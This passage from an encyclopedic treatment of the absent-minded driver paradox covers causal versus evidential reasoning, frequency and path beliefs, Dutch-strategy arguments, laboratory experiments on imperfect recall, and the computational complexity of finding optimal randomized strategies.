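The first term covers the case where the driver is at the first exit, and the second term covers the case where he is at the second. Solving for V gives 4*p* − 3*p*², which is the payoff as judged from the bar, so the best *p* is 2/3. But to get this agreement, the driver has to ignore something he can work out. If this is the first exit, the next one is the second, where the rule *p* = 2/3 is worth 2, not 4/3. He uses 4/3 only because that is the value he will assign to the trip when he gets there.

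### Whether a change of mind would happen only once

Aumann and colleagues called the control that Piccione and Rubinstein gave the driver over later exits a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied that one could say the same of any assumption, including Aumann and colleagues' own. They asked why a driver who changes his mind now should believe that this is a single event rather than evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances recur. More generally, they asked what entitles anyone to assume that a rational person behaves like a collection of independent agents.

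Two of Aumann and colleagues' premises are in tension: the driver knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, and he controls only his action at the present one. If an argument convinces him to leave at this exit, he should expect it to convince him at the other one too, yet he is supposed to evaluate leaving as though his behavior there were unaffected. This is reasonable for an impulsive deviation, since a driver who turns off because something startled him has learned little about his behavior elsewhere, but much less reasonable for a deviation he has reasoned his way into. Aumann and colleagues can reply that they are asking what his action here causes, not predicting what he will do at the other exit. They hold his behavior there fixed because his action here does not change how he would choose at the other exit. Whether they should evaluate his action this way is a general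 question in decision theory.

Piccione and Rubinstein also explained why the assumption needs more defense here than usual. With perfect recall, an agent's beliefs at any point do not depend on what his earlier selves chose, and he can work out what his later selves will do by reasoning backward from the end. The absent-minded driver's beliefs do depend on his choices at earlier exits, and he made those choices facing the same decision he faces now. Treating his present choice as independent of them is therefore an additional assumption.

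Lipman took neither side. He described the view that the rule the driver picks now will govern this exit and all later ones, which leads to 4/9, but he objected to the idea that there is "one true way" to model how a forgetful agent sees his situation. Piccione and Rubinstein fully agreed. Rabinowicz held that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan. This fits the action-optimal calculation, in which a driver with a coin values the trip more at an exit than in the bar but still gains nothing by deviating there.

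Piccione and Rubinstein's question does not reinstate the 4/9 rule either. The rule requires a change of mind to apply at later exits but not at earlier ones. They asked about identical circumstances later on, but the circumstances at an exit the driver has already passed were identical too.

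## Causal and evidential reasoning at the exit

Suppose the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3, but when he reaches an exit he considers tossing a fair coin instead. If this is the first exit, he may soon face the same decision again in the same state of mind. If it is the second, he has already faced it. Can he assume that if he switches to the coin here, he also does so at the other exit?

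Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it causes. Choosing a fair coin at one exit doesn't change which coin the driver used earlier or make him choose the same one later, so he holds his rule at the other exit fixed. An agent who follows evidential decision theory instead judges an act by what he should expect given that he performs it. A driver who finds himself choosing a fair coin has evidence about how he chooses at exits, so he should expect a fair coin at the other exit as well.

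Philosophers usually contrast the two theories using Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it is full, but taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains. The driver's problem needs no predictor. The LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect.

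Neither side in the original dispute used the terms "causal" and "evidential", which Schwarz (2015) supplied in *Lost memories and useless coins*. He reads Piccione and Rubinstein as implicitly evidential, because their driver expects to use his new rule at the next exit too. Aumann and colleagues' objection about control over the other exit is causal.

### The four pairings

Let *p* be the rule the driver considers for this exit, and *q* the rule he thinks he uses at the other. A causal driver holds *q* fixed and looks for the best *p*. He can settle on a rule only if *p* = *q* is among the best choices for that *q*. An evidential driver sets *q* equal to *p* and looks for the best *p*. Either driver can have frequency beliefs or path beliefs about where he is.

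With causal reasoning and frequency beliefs, using *p* now is worth

(4*p* + 4*q* − 6*pq*)/(1 + *q*).

This is Aumann and colleagues' calculation, and the only rule the driver can settle on is 2/3. But once he believes that *q* = 2/3, every *p* is worth 1.6 to him, so he has no reason to prefer 2/3. In his 2008 draft, Schwarz asks how a driver who is indifferent among all coins can be certain that he picks the 2/3 coin at the other exit. A driver who planned in the bar can answer that he remembers the plan and sees no reason to drop it, but one who set out without a plan can't say this.

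With evidential reasoning and frequency beliefs, *q* = *p* turns the same formula into

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*).

Milano and Perea's driver maximizes this quantity, which peaks at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Schwarz traces the formula to the appendix of *Remarks on the absentminded driver*.

With evidential reasoning and path beliefs, the three endings have the same probabilities as they did in the bar, so each rule is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and *p* = 2/3 is best. This driver also ranks all the other rules as he did in the bar, which matters if he does not have a coin with the ideal bias. If he can only exit, continue or toss a fair coin, he values these options at 0, 1 and 1.25, so he tosses the coin. A causal driver with frequency beliefs cannot settle on any of the three, because he prefers to continue if he expects to toss the coin, to exit if he expects to continue, and to continue if he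 expects to exit.

Causal reasoning with path beliefs is the awkward case. The driver thinks he is at the second exit with probability *q*/2, so exiting is worth 2*q*. Continuing is worth (1 − *q*/2)(4 − 3*q*) + *q*/2. The two are equal where

1.5*q*² − 6.5*q* + 4 = 0,

which gives *q* = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. This matches the cut-off in Schwarz's draft.

Whether the driver can settle on a coin with that bias depends on how he expects the coin to behave. If he trusts its known odds, he is indifferent among all coins at *q* = 0.74 and can keep to that one. But a consistent halver, as an earlier section explained, must think that a coin with bias *p* has only a *p*/(2 − *p*) chance of sending him on if this is the first exit. For the 0.74 coin, that chance is about 0.59. Deciding to continue without a coin would still be certain to send him on, since *p*/(2 − *p*) is 1 when *p* is 1.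 He then values exiting and continuing at 1.49 each and the coin at only 1.32, so he would rather not toss it. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, shows that whatever bias the driver expects to use, his best reply is to exit for certain or to continue for certain, and that once he expects to act on either decision, he prefers the other.

In his draft, Schwarz looked for a way to bring this driver back to 2/3. The driver is absolutely certain that he will make the same choice at every exit, so perhaps even a causal reasoner should ignore possibilities in which his choices differ. That would give up much of what separates the two theories, because causal decision theorists distinguish being sure that two choices will match from being able to change one by changing the other.

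The table adds Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule for comparison.

| Reasoning | Belief about location | Rule | Expected payoff in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Frequency | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Path | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Causal | Path | 0.74, if he trusts the coin's odds; otherwise none | 1.32 |
| Evidential | Frequency | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| New rule applies here and later, not earlier | Frequency, fixed by the old rule | 4/9 | 1.19 |

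### Why 4/9 and 0.53 differ

In the last two rows, a driver at the first exit expects to use his new rule at the second as well. The rows differ in what he believes about the exit he may already have passed. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver keeps the belief that fits his old rule while he compares new ones, and 4/9 is then the only rule he would not want to replace. The evidential driver revises his belief for each rule he considers, because choosing a higher *p* now is evidence that he used a higher *p* before.

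This pushes him toward continuing more often. A driver who follows the 4/9 rule values the trip at 1.19 if he is at the first exit and at 2.67 if he is at the second, where he can no longer end up in the disastrous area, so being at the second exit is good news. If his belief about where he is stays fixed, a slight increase in *p* from 4/9 neither helps nor hurts. If the increase also makes it more likely that he has already passed the first exit, it looks like an improvement, as do further increases until *p* reaches 0.53.

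A causal decision theorist would say that this driver chooses his coin because it gives him welcome evidence that he is past the first exit, even though the coin can't put him there. But the 4/9 rule isn't straightforwardly causal either. A causal reasoner could accept it only if his choice now settled what he does at a later exit, and Aumann and colleagues deny that it does.

### The driver without a coin

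Schwarz also considers the driver who cannot randomize. He divides the driver's uncertainty into three possibilities, including what the driver would do at the second exit if he is now at the first:

| Action now | First exit, would continue at the second | First exit, would leave at the second | Second exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Continue | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Let *c* be the driver's confidence that he will continue. For a causal reasoner, continuing is better when *c* is low and exiting is better when *c* is high. The value of *c* at which the two are equally good depends on how his choices at the two exits are related.

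Suppose he is certain that he does the same thing at both exits, which Schwarz calls uniformity. If he is someone who continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so the three possibilities have probabilities *c*/2, 1 − *c* and *c*/2. Exiting is worth 2*c* and continuing is worth 4 − 3*c*, so the cut-off is 4/5. Without uniformity, he can treat his choices at the two exits as independent. With frequency beliefs, the probabilities are then in the ratio *c* : 1 − *c* : *c*, and the cut-off is 2/3.

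In either case the decision is unstable, because leaning toward one action makes the other look better. Schwarz's blog post compares the driver to a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo while Death, an excellent predictor of people's movements, waits in the city he expects the man to choose. The driver may deliberate until his confidence reaches the cut-off, where he is left undecided because he has no reason to prefer either action.

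Uniformity is natural for a driver who reasons the same way at both exits, but it is harder to defend if his reasoning leaves him undecided. He may then break the tie differently at each exit, and Schwarz notes that deliberation can weaken the link between the two choices in this way.

An evidential driver doesn't have this problem. If he continues, he should expect to continue at every exit and end up at the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he exits, he must be at the first exit, because he would have left the first time he reached one, so his payoff is 0. He therefore continues as planned, whatever he believes about his location. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the conflict arose in full when the driver cannot randomize, but on an evidential view that is the version in which it disappears most easily.

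### Two models from Milano and Perea

Milano and Perea wanted to avoid splitting the driver into separate agents, and they offer two models. In one of them, the driver is unsure how absentminded he will be. If he is absentminded at an exit, he drives past it even if he planned to leave, and then forgets it. He may be absentminded at neither exit, only at the first, only at the second, or at both:

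| Plan | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

These four possibilities exclude one another, and his plan doesn't affect which is true, so the standard theory of decision under uncertainty applies. Suppose he gives "first only" a probability of 0.25 and "both" a probability of 0.1. Planning to leave is worth 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, so he plans to leave. When he notices an exit, he can rule out being absentminded at both. The probability of "first only" rises to 0.25/0.9, so leaving is now worth about 1.11, and he still prefers it. Whatever the numbers are, ruling out "both" cannot change which plan is better, because either plan would lead to the motel in that case.

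The model is consistent, but it describes a different driver. The original driver notices every exit and decides at each one, whereas this one sometimes drives past an exit without deciding anything. Milano and Perea acknowledge reformulating the story. Their reformulation also leaves out an attractive plan. A driver who forgets only the exits he passes absentmindedly could, if alert at both, continue at the first and leave at the second.

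Their 0.53 comes from their other model, which keeps the original story. Combining the three endings with two moments gives six possibilities. When the driver sees an exit, he rules out the one in which he has already left the highway and rescales the probabilities of the other five. Those probabilities all depend on the rule he is considering, which is why the result agrees with evidential reasoning and frequency beliefs.

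Milano and Perea note that "imaging", a different way of revising beliefs, would give 2/3. The driver moves the weight of the excluded possibility to the most similar remaining one, instead of spreading it over all five. Here, the most similar possibility is being at the first exit of the same trip. Each trip then keeps its prior weight, so imaging amounts to having path beliefs. Milano and Perea reject imaging because it exposes the driver to a Dutch strategy.

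### What the Dutch-strategy theorem supports

A Dutch strategy is a set of bets, offered at different times, that an agent is willing to accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Milano and Perea's bets are on whether the driver ends up somewhere safe (home or the motel). Someone offers him one bet in the bar and another at every exit he reaches. If he ends up somewhere safe, he has reached both exits, so he takes the exit bet twice.

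Let *r* be the probability of ending up somewhere safe as he judges it in the bar, and *s* the probability as he judges it at an exit. Milano and Perea prove that, if neither is 0 or 1, he is immune to Dutch strategies of this form exactly when

*s*/(1 − *s*) = 2*r*/(1 − *r*).

In words, reaching an exit must double the odds. A driver who follows the 2/3 rule starts with odds of 2 to 1, so at an exit they should be 4 to 1, which is what frequency beliefs give him. With path beliefs they stay at 2 to 1, and he would accept both of these bets:

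| Bet | Ends up somewhere safe | Ends up in the disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar | +12 | −22 |
| At each exit | −10, twice | +21 |
| Total | −8 | −1 |

At odds of 2 to 1, the bet in the bar is worth 0.67 on average and a single exit bet is worth 0.33. Yet the driver loses money however the trip ends. If he held frequency beliefs, he would expect to lose 3.80 on the exit bet and would refuse it.

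Milano and Perea conclude that 0.53 is the only plan that is both optimal at an exit and immune to a Dutch strategy. But the theorem restricts only how *r* and *s* are related, and it applies whatever rule the driver follows. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and gives safety a probability of 4/5 at an exit is immune, as is one who continues with probability 4/9 and gives safety a probability of 8/13. The theorem therefore supports frequency beliefs, at least for bets judged one at a time, but does not favor 0.53 over 2/3.

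The claim that 0.53 is optimal at an exit has to come from the evidential calculation, which fits badly with how Milano and Perea treat the bets. They have the driver evaluate an exit bet causally, counting only the payoff from accepting it now, on the ground that he has no immediate control over whether he bets at the other exit. But when he chooses *p*, they treat his choice as applying to both exits.

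Suppose the driver reasons about the bets the way he reasons about driving. He continues with probability 0.53, has frequency beliefs, and assumes that if he accepts an exit bet now, he accepts it at every exit. In the bar, he can take a bet that loses 25 if he ends up somewhere safe and wins 35 otherwise, which is worth about 3.35 to him. At each exit, he can take a bet that wins 10 if he ends up somewhere safe and loses 40 otherwise. He now thinks safety has a probability of 0.69 and expects to win the 10 twice if he is safe, so accepting seems worth about 1.44. He takes both bets. If he ends up somewhere safe, he loses 25 and wins 20, and if he ends up in the disastrous area, he wins 35 and loses 40, so he loses 5 overall either way.

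The driver could avoid the loss by judging each exit bet on its own. But if he also held his behavior at the other exit fixed when choosing *p*, he would be back at 2/3. Since choosing 0.53 also earns him less over many trips, it is hard to see a reason to choose it.

### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The halver in the first betting example can avoid the loss too, by reasoning evidentially. If accepting the exit bet means accepting it at both exits, the bet is worth −20 × 2/3 + 21 × 1/3, or about −6.33, so he refuses. Each belief rule thus seems to need its own decision theory. In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), the philosopher Briggs used Dutch books and scoring rules, which measure how accurate beliefs are, to argue that evidential decision theorists should be halvers and causal decision theorists thirders. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for choice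 under imperfect recall in 2022.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, turn the two combinations into tests of a strategy. A strategy passes the causal test if it is action-optimal under frequency beliefs. It passes the evidential test if an agent with path beliefs has no reason to change her rule for the whole of any one information set while keeping to the strategy at all the others. A planning-optimal strategy passes both tests.

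The previous section showed why the optimal plan passes the causal test. In the evidential test, the agent's rule at a given information set doesn't affect whether she ever reaches that set, or what she earns if she doesn't. With path beliefs, the courses of events that pass through the set keep their relative prior weights. So the rule that looks best to her when she gets there also contributes most to her expected payoff as judged from the start, and she can't improve an already optimal plan by changing her rule there.

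Counting decisions helps explain both results. A trip past the first exit contains two decisions, and each should count once. Under frequency beliefs the trip counts twice, and a driver who reasons causally considers one decision each time. Under path beliefs the trip counts once, and a driver who reasons evidentially considers both decisions together. The other two pairings give the wrong weights. If the driver combines frequency beliefs with evidential reasoning, he gives too much weight to trips that get past the first exit, so he underestimates the chance of reaching the disastrous area and is too willing to leave. If he combines path beliefs with causal reasoning, he gives too little weight to the decision at the second exit and continues too often.

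Of the two successful pairings, evidential reasoning with path beliefs can be the stricter test. In the three-exit example with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, three rules pass under causal reasoning with frequency beliefs, but only one of them is the best plan. Only the best plan passes under evidential reasoning with path beliefs, because the driver has a single information set and in effect solves the planning problem again. This advantage can disappear when there are several information sets. The man who planned to enter L both times still passes both tests, because each entry is its own information set and neither is worth changing by itself. Tewolde and colleagues note that the two tests always agree when there is no absentmindedness.

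This result doesn't show that evidential reasoning is safe in general. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which, he argues, evidential reasoners accept a guaranteed loss whether they are halvers or thirders. The test above assumes that an agent's choice is evidence only about other points in the same information set. If waking in a red room and waking in a blue room are otherwise symmetrical, someone who wakes in the red room might reasonably take her choice as evidence of what she would do in the blue room, and the result would not cover her.

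Path beliefs also pose a difficulty because they can change sharply in response to irrelevant details. Briggs counted this as a reason to prefer thirding, whatever one thinks about decision theory. Suppose the researchers put Sleeping Beauty in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other, in random order. She wakes and sees red. If the coin landed heads, she had an even chance of ever seeing a red room, while after tails she was certain to see one at some point. A halver who updates on having seen a red room lowers her probability for heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and she would do the same if she saw blue.

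The dispute over beliefs continues in Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), in which Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, and Ackermans argues that she must lower it when she learns that someone has woken her today. He is arguing against Lewisian halvers, named after David Lewis, who raise the probability of heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. The evidential test uses a version of halving on which Beauty would stay at 1/2 on learning this, so his argument doesn't directly threaten the test. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, thinks that the driver's problem was always about beliefs of this kind, which concern "here" and "now", and that a symmetry principle for such beliefs yields the favored solution.

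### Choosing a policy instead of an act

On the updateless view, which Wei Dai's objection to action-optimality reflects, an agent at any point follows the policy that would have been best to adopt from the start. The driver therefore repeats the calculation he made in the bar and continues with probability 2/3. He doesn't need a probability for being at the first exit, so he doesn't have to choose between halving and thirding.

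He can evaluate bets in the same way. Accepting both bets in the first betting table loses 8 or 1, so he rejects that policy. Buying the forgetful passenger's ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average, so he adopts that policy. If he reasons this way from the start, he also avoids the inferior plan in the password problem, because he compares whole plans. Halpern and Pass's proposed equilibrium is related, but it relies on commitment. The updateless agent doesn't need commitment, because he would choose the same policy whenever he reconsidered.

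The main objection is that such an agent can act on probabilities he knows to be out of date. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads he pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so the updateless agent pays, even though he knows the coin landed tails and he will get nothing in return. Many people find this irrational. Paying violates the second of Piccione and Rubinstein's two principles, that one should maximize expected payoff given one's present beliefs.

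This objection is much weaker against the driver, because reaching an exit doesn't rule out any of the ways his trip could go. Milano and Perea would object that he ignores what he learns from seeing an exit, but ignoring it earns him more on average than following their advice.

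## What people do in laboratory versions of the problem

An experiment on the driver's problem needs people who don't know which exit they are at. But ordinary subjects remember what they chose a minute ago, and a subject who knows she is at the second exit will leave. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither induce absentmindedness nor control for it. Researchers have tried replacing the forgetful driver with two people, overloading subjects until they forget, and hiding from them which exit a choice applies to. Each method affects which account of the driver the results can test.

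### Two people in place of one driver

Huck and Müller used the first method to test Gilboa's version of the problem. Two subjects form a team and receive the same payoff. One decides at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knows which exit is hers.

The equilibrium subjects reached depended on how the experimenters paired them. When subjects met a new partner each time, Huck and Müller found strong support for the symmetric equilibrium, in which both continue at the planning-optimal rate. When subjects kept the same partner, pairs settled on one member continuing and the other exiting, according to the summary in Deck and Sarangi (2006), *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. A single driver cannot divide the roles this way, so random pairing matches his situation more closely.

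In Huck and Müller's experiment, people found the symmetric equilibrium with practice. The experiment could not test Aumann and colleagues' claim that the driver controls only his present choice, because each subject actually controlled only one choice. It also did not compare plans with actions, because Huck and Müller did not ask for plans.

Deck and Sarangi also object that a subject who exits is gambling with her partner's money as well as her own, and that she may want to leave her partner something to decide. Either consideration could affect how often she exits, and neither applies to the absent-minded driver, who has no partner.

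### Distracting people until they forget

Psychologists have found that people remember less when they attend to two things at once. Deck and Sarangi used this effect in an experiment with 54 students at the University of Arkansas, who took part on handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. Each subject had two tasks in each of 30 five-second periods. One was to match a letter for ten cents, and the other was to choose whether to exit or stay on a "map" with two exits and three payoffs. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The subject's first choice on a map counted at the first exit, and the second choice counted at the second exit.

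Subjects saw each map a second time even if they had exited the first time, in which case the second choice had no effect. Otherwise, they would have seen a map again only if they had stayed. Every trip therefore contains two visits, so frequency beliefs and path beliefs agree, and the results cannot help decide between thirders and halvers. Under this design, causal and evidential reasoning both lead to the planning-optimal rule. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation still leads to exiting more often than that, because the extra visit doesn't change the relative weights of the two visits that matter.

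After the 30 periods, subjects took a memory test. They averaged 7.5 correct answers out of 14, not counting the first and last maps, which people tend to remember. Guessing would average 7. They recognized 63 percent of the maps they had seen but also thought they had seen 55 percent of the new ones. This is good evidence of poor memory, though a subject might have recognized a map after eight or nine periods and still failed to recognize it at the end.

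The table gives the share of subjects who left at the first exit on the six maps where the second exit pays most. The two middle columns show what the best plan and the time-consistent rule predict.

| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Best plan | Time-consistent rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $5, $2 | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| $2, $5, $3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| $3, $5, $1 | 75% | 83% | 69% |
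| $2, $4, $1 | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| $1, $4, $3 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| $2, $5, $4 | 0% | 0% | 64% |

The first map uses the payoffs from the absent-minded driver problem with a dollar added to each. Only 14 percent of subjects reached the second exit, and the average payoff was about $1.77, less than the $2 they would have earned by always staying on the road. Deck and Sarangi concluded that many subjects were caught in the paradox on the first two maps.

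The last two maps make this hard to accept. Neither account gives a reason to exit on either map, but 64 percent of subjects left at the first exit on the last one. Only 36 percent did so on the map above it, which is identical except that every payoff is a dollar lower. Deck and Sarangi found this perplexing. They considered false memory, in which a subject wrongly thinks she has already seen a map and so believes she is at the second exit, but they expected that to affect every map. On five of the six maps, between 64 and 77 percent left at the first exit, although the best plan varies from never leaving there to leaving three times in four. A general readiness to exit under time pressure would explain most of the results in the table.

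On the three maps where the end of the road paid most, however, over 40 percent of subjects stayed every time, compared with under 2 percent expected from guessing, so they were not choosing blindly. They also do not seem to have had similar probabilities of staying. On each appearance of the driver's map, 36 percent stayed. If everyone had randomized at that rate, a subject's two choices would have matched about 54 percent of the time, but they matched 73 percent of the time. Much of the variation was therefore between people, with some inclined to exit and others to stay.

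To measure plans, Deck and Sarangi had subjects finish by programming a "futuristic car" to exit or stay at both exits. On the driver's map, 54 percent told the car to stay but had themselves left at the first exit. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014) pointed out in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that this comparison is unfair, because subjects could randomize afresh at each exit when they drove, but the car had to do the same thing at both. Someone who wanted to continue with probability 2/3 would have told the car to stay, but would still have left at the first exit a third of the time when driving herself. The mismatch was also about as common on the last map in the table, where no paradox arises. Only 30 percent of subjects ended up where they had sent the car on that map, compared with 24 and 31 percent on the first two.

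### Letting subjects choose their odds

Levati and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They gave 144 students in Jena, Germany, as much time as they liked and let them state a continuation probability directly. For each map, a subject filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from the urn at random.

In the planning stage, subjects chose one urn per map, and the computer used that urn at both exits. In the action stage, each map appeared twice, scattered among 144 decisions, and subjects chose an urn each time. The maps used 14 sets of payoffs, each shown in four background colors to make the maps harder to remember. Ten of the sets produce the paradox, including the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. Subjects saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from earlier trips.

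For half the subjects, the choice made at a map's first appearance always counted at the first exit and the choice made at its second appearance at the second exit, so they were absentminded only if they forgot having seen the map before. Levati and colleagues call this "induced" absentmindedness. For the other half, it was "imposed". The computer randomly decided which of the two choices counted at which exit, so even a subject with a perfect memory could not know which exit she was at. Within each group, half the subjects also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

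With the driver's payoffs, where the best plan is to continue 67 percent of the time, the average choices were:

| Absentmindedness | Asked to guess the exit? | Planned to continue | Chose to continue at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| Induced | No | 77% | 53% |
| Imposed | Yes | 74% | 69% |
| Imposed | No | 80% | 76% |

Subjects' plans were sensible but too moderate. Across the ten paradox trees, the average planned probability of continuing correlated with the best probability at 0.91. But when the best plan was to continue 75 percent of the time, subjects planned to continue 61 to 64 percent of the time, and when it was 25 percent, they planned on 37 to 45 percent.

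Subjects at an exit continued less often than they had planned. This held for all ten trees in all four groups, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 35 of the 40 comparisons. On average, subjects continued 69 percent as often as planned when absentmindedness was induced and 85 percent as often when it was imposed. Levati and colleagues conclude that people who cannot commit themselves are prone to the inconsistency that Piccione and Rubinstein described.

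### What else could explain the difference

Some subjects in the induced groups may have known more than the absent-minded driver would about which exit they were at. They continued slightly less often when they were at the second exit, by about two percentage points after Levati and colleagues adjusted for how far the session had gone. They also knew that early maps were more likely to be first appearances, so they could sensibly continue early in the session and exit later. The imposed groups are a better test because subjects in them could not use memory or timing to work out which exit a choice would count at.

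In those groups the drop was much smaller than the theory suggests. A driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 and then followed Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation would switch to 1/3, or eventually settle on 4/9. With the same payoffs, the imposed groups continued 69 and 76 percent of the time, still more often than under the best plan. In the group that made no guesses, the difference from their plans was not significant.

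A simpler explanation, which Levati and colleagues suggest, is that people sometimes behave as if they knew where they were. In the imposed group that guessed their location, subjects on the driver's map continued 75 percent of the time when they guessed that they were at the first exit, about as often as they had planned, but only 59 percent of the time when they guessed the second. Their guesses were no more accurate than a coin toss. The explanation would also fit behavior on a tree with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where one should always exit. Subjects planned to continue there 2 percent of the time but did so 23 percent of the time at an exit. The paradox does not arise on this tree, and continuing makes sense only for someone who is already at the second exit.

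Risk attitudes seem less important. Levati and colleagues paid a small amount for each of many decisions to discourage caution, and compared bets across the groups to separate the effects of memory and willingness to gamble. They note that a taste for risk could explain acting on a guess, but consider this implausible. Confusion about the rules is also unlikely to be the main cause, since more than 90 percent of planning choices were optimal on the trees with an obvious answer.

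The order of the stages is a bigger concern, because planning always came first. Even in the imposed groups, where the timing of a map gave no clue to the exit, subjects continued less often as the action stage went on. The fitted decline over the whole stage was about 4 percentage points in one group and 13 in the other. Part of the difference between plans and actions could therefore be due to fatigue or drift. Subjects also had little financial reason to be careful, because with the driver's payoffs, continuing at the 4/9 rate instead of 2/3 costs about one euro cent per trip.

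The results are also less damaging to Aumann and colleagues than they first appear. Their account predicts no change only if the plan is optimal. A subject who expects to continue at the other exit more often than the optimal plan prescribes should exit at this one. Subjects did plan to continue too often on the driver's map and on most of the trees where one should continue half the time or less. On three other trees they planned to continue too seldom, so one-choice reasoning implies that they should continue more at an exit, but they continued less. The drop there was large in the induced groups and only 1 to 7 percentage points in the imposed groups. So neither account describes the subjects well, and the experiment's clearest finding is that people give too much weight to a hunch about where they are.

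### Later work

There has been little follow-up, and there seems to be no direct replication. The economics index IDEAS lists only one study, by Levati and colleagues (in draft and published versions), that cites the 2009 version of Deck and Sarangi's *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*.

*Temptation and Retirement Accounts* (Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues, 2020) adapted the problem to investing. The 27 subjects first said whether they should put their savings in a safe asset worth 1 or a risky one worth 0 or 4. They then tried to count exit signs that flashed too fast to count, and chose again. Sixteen chose the safe asset both times, eight switched from safe to risky, and three did something else. All eight who switched were risk-averse according to a questionnaire, and six said they were very confident that they had counted correctly. Salaghe and colleagues therefore suspect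 that temptation and overconfidence led them to switch.

This experiment does not reproduce the driver's problem, because a coin toss determined which exit the subject reached and she made only one choice on the road. The risky asset was worth 2 on average, twice as much as the safe one, whereas a driver who plans always to exit is certain to get 0. A subject who switched to the risky asset was therefore giving up a plan that had never maximized her expected payoff. In their pilot studies, Salaghe and colleagues found that many subjects did not choose the safe asset when asked what they planned to do, and changed the question to what they should do.

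## How hard it is to find the best randomized strategy

The driver can find his best plan with a line of calculus because he has one information set, two actions and at most two visits. A problem with thousands of information sets requires a computer. How quickly the computation grows with the size of the tree depends on whether we want the best plan or only a plan that passes the causal or evidential test.

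### From trees to polynomials and back

The probability of reaching an ending is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the chance moves on the way there. The expected payoff is the sum of these products, each multiplied by its ending's payoff, so it is a polynomial in the action probabilities. Each visit to an information set contributes one factor from that set, so the degree in that set's probabilities can be as high as the largest number of visits on any one path. That number is two for the driver and seventeen on a road with seventeen exits.

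The conversion also works in the other direction. Gimbert and colleagues describe a one-to-one correspondence between such problems and polynomials, and Tewolde and colleagues illustrate it with

2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*,

where each variable lies between 0 and 1. To build a decision problem with this expected payoff, give each variable its own information set with two actions, Go and Stop, and let the variable be the probability of Go. A chance move first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first term, the agent chooses at *x* twice and at *y* once, and she gets 4 if she always goes. If it picks the second, she chooses once at each of *x*, *y* and *z*, and she gets −6 if she always goes. Stopping anywhere ends the problem with a payoff of 0. Her expected payoff is

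½ × 4*x*²*y* + ½ × (−6)*xyz* = 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*.

The payoffs are twice the coefficients to make up for the chance move. The agent reaches *z* only if chance picks the second term, so she should stop there and go on everywhere else, which gives an expected payoff of 2. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction for a polynomial with a constant term. The constant term becomes an ending that the chance move reaches directly.

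A fast method for solving every decision problem with imperfect recall would therefore also be a fast method for maximizing every polynomial of this kind. Mathematicians already had good reason to think no such method exists.

### The best plan

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a single decision maker with perfect recall can find her best plan in polynomial time. They also proved that with imperfect recall the task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe there is none.

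Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best plan is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree only three moves deep. A simple example shows why such a small tree can be difficult. An agent names one person from a list, forgets whom she named, and then names someone from the list again. She gets 1 if the two people are different and know each other, and 0 otherwise. Every pure strategy names the same person twice and so gets 0. But if *k* people on the list all know one another, she can choose among them with equal probability. She then gets 0 only when she picks the same person twice, so her expected payoff is 1 − 1/*k*. By a theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965, no strategy does better than using this method with the largest such group. Computing her best payoff is therefore equivalent to finding the size of that group, which is a well-known NP-hard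 problem.

The long list of actions makes this example hard. With one information set and two actions, as in the driver's problem, the payoff is a polynomial in one variable, and a computer can easily find its maximum.

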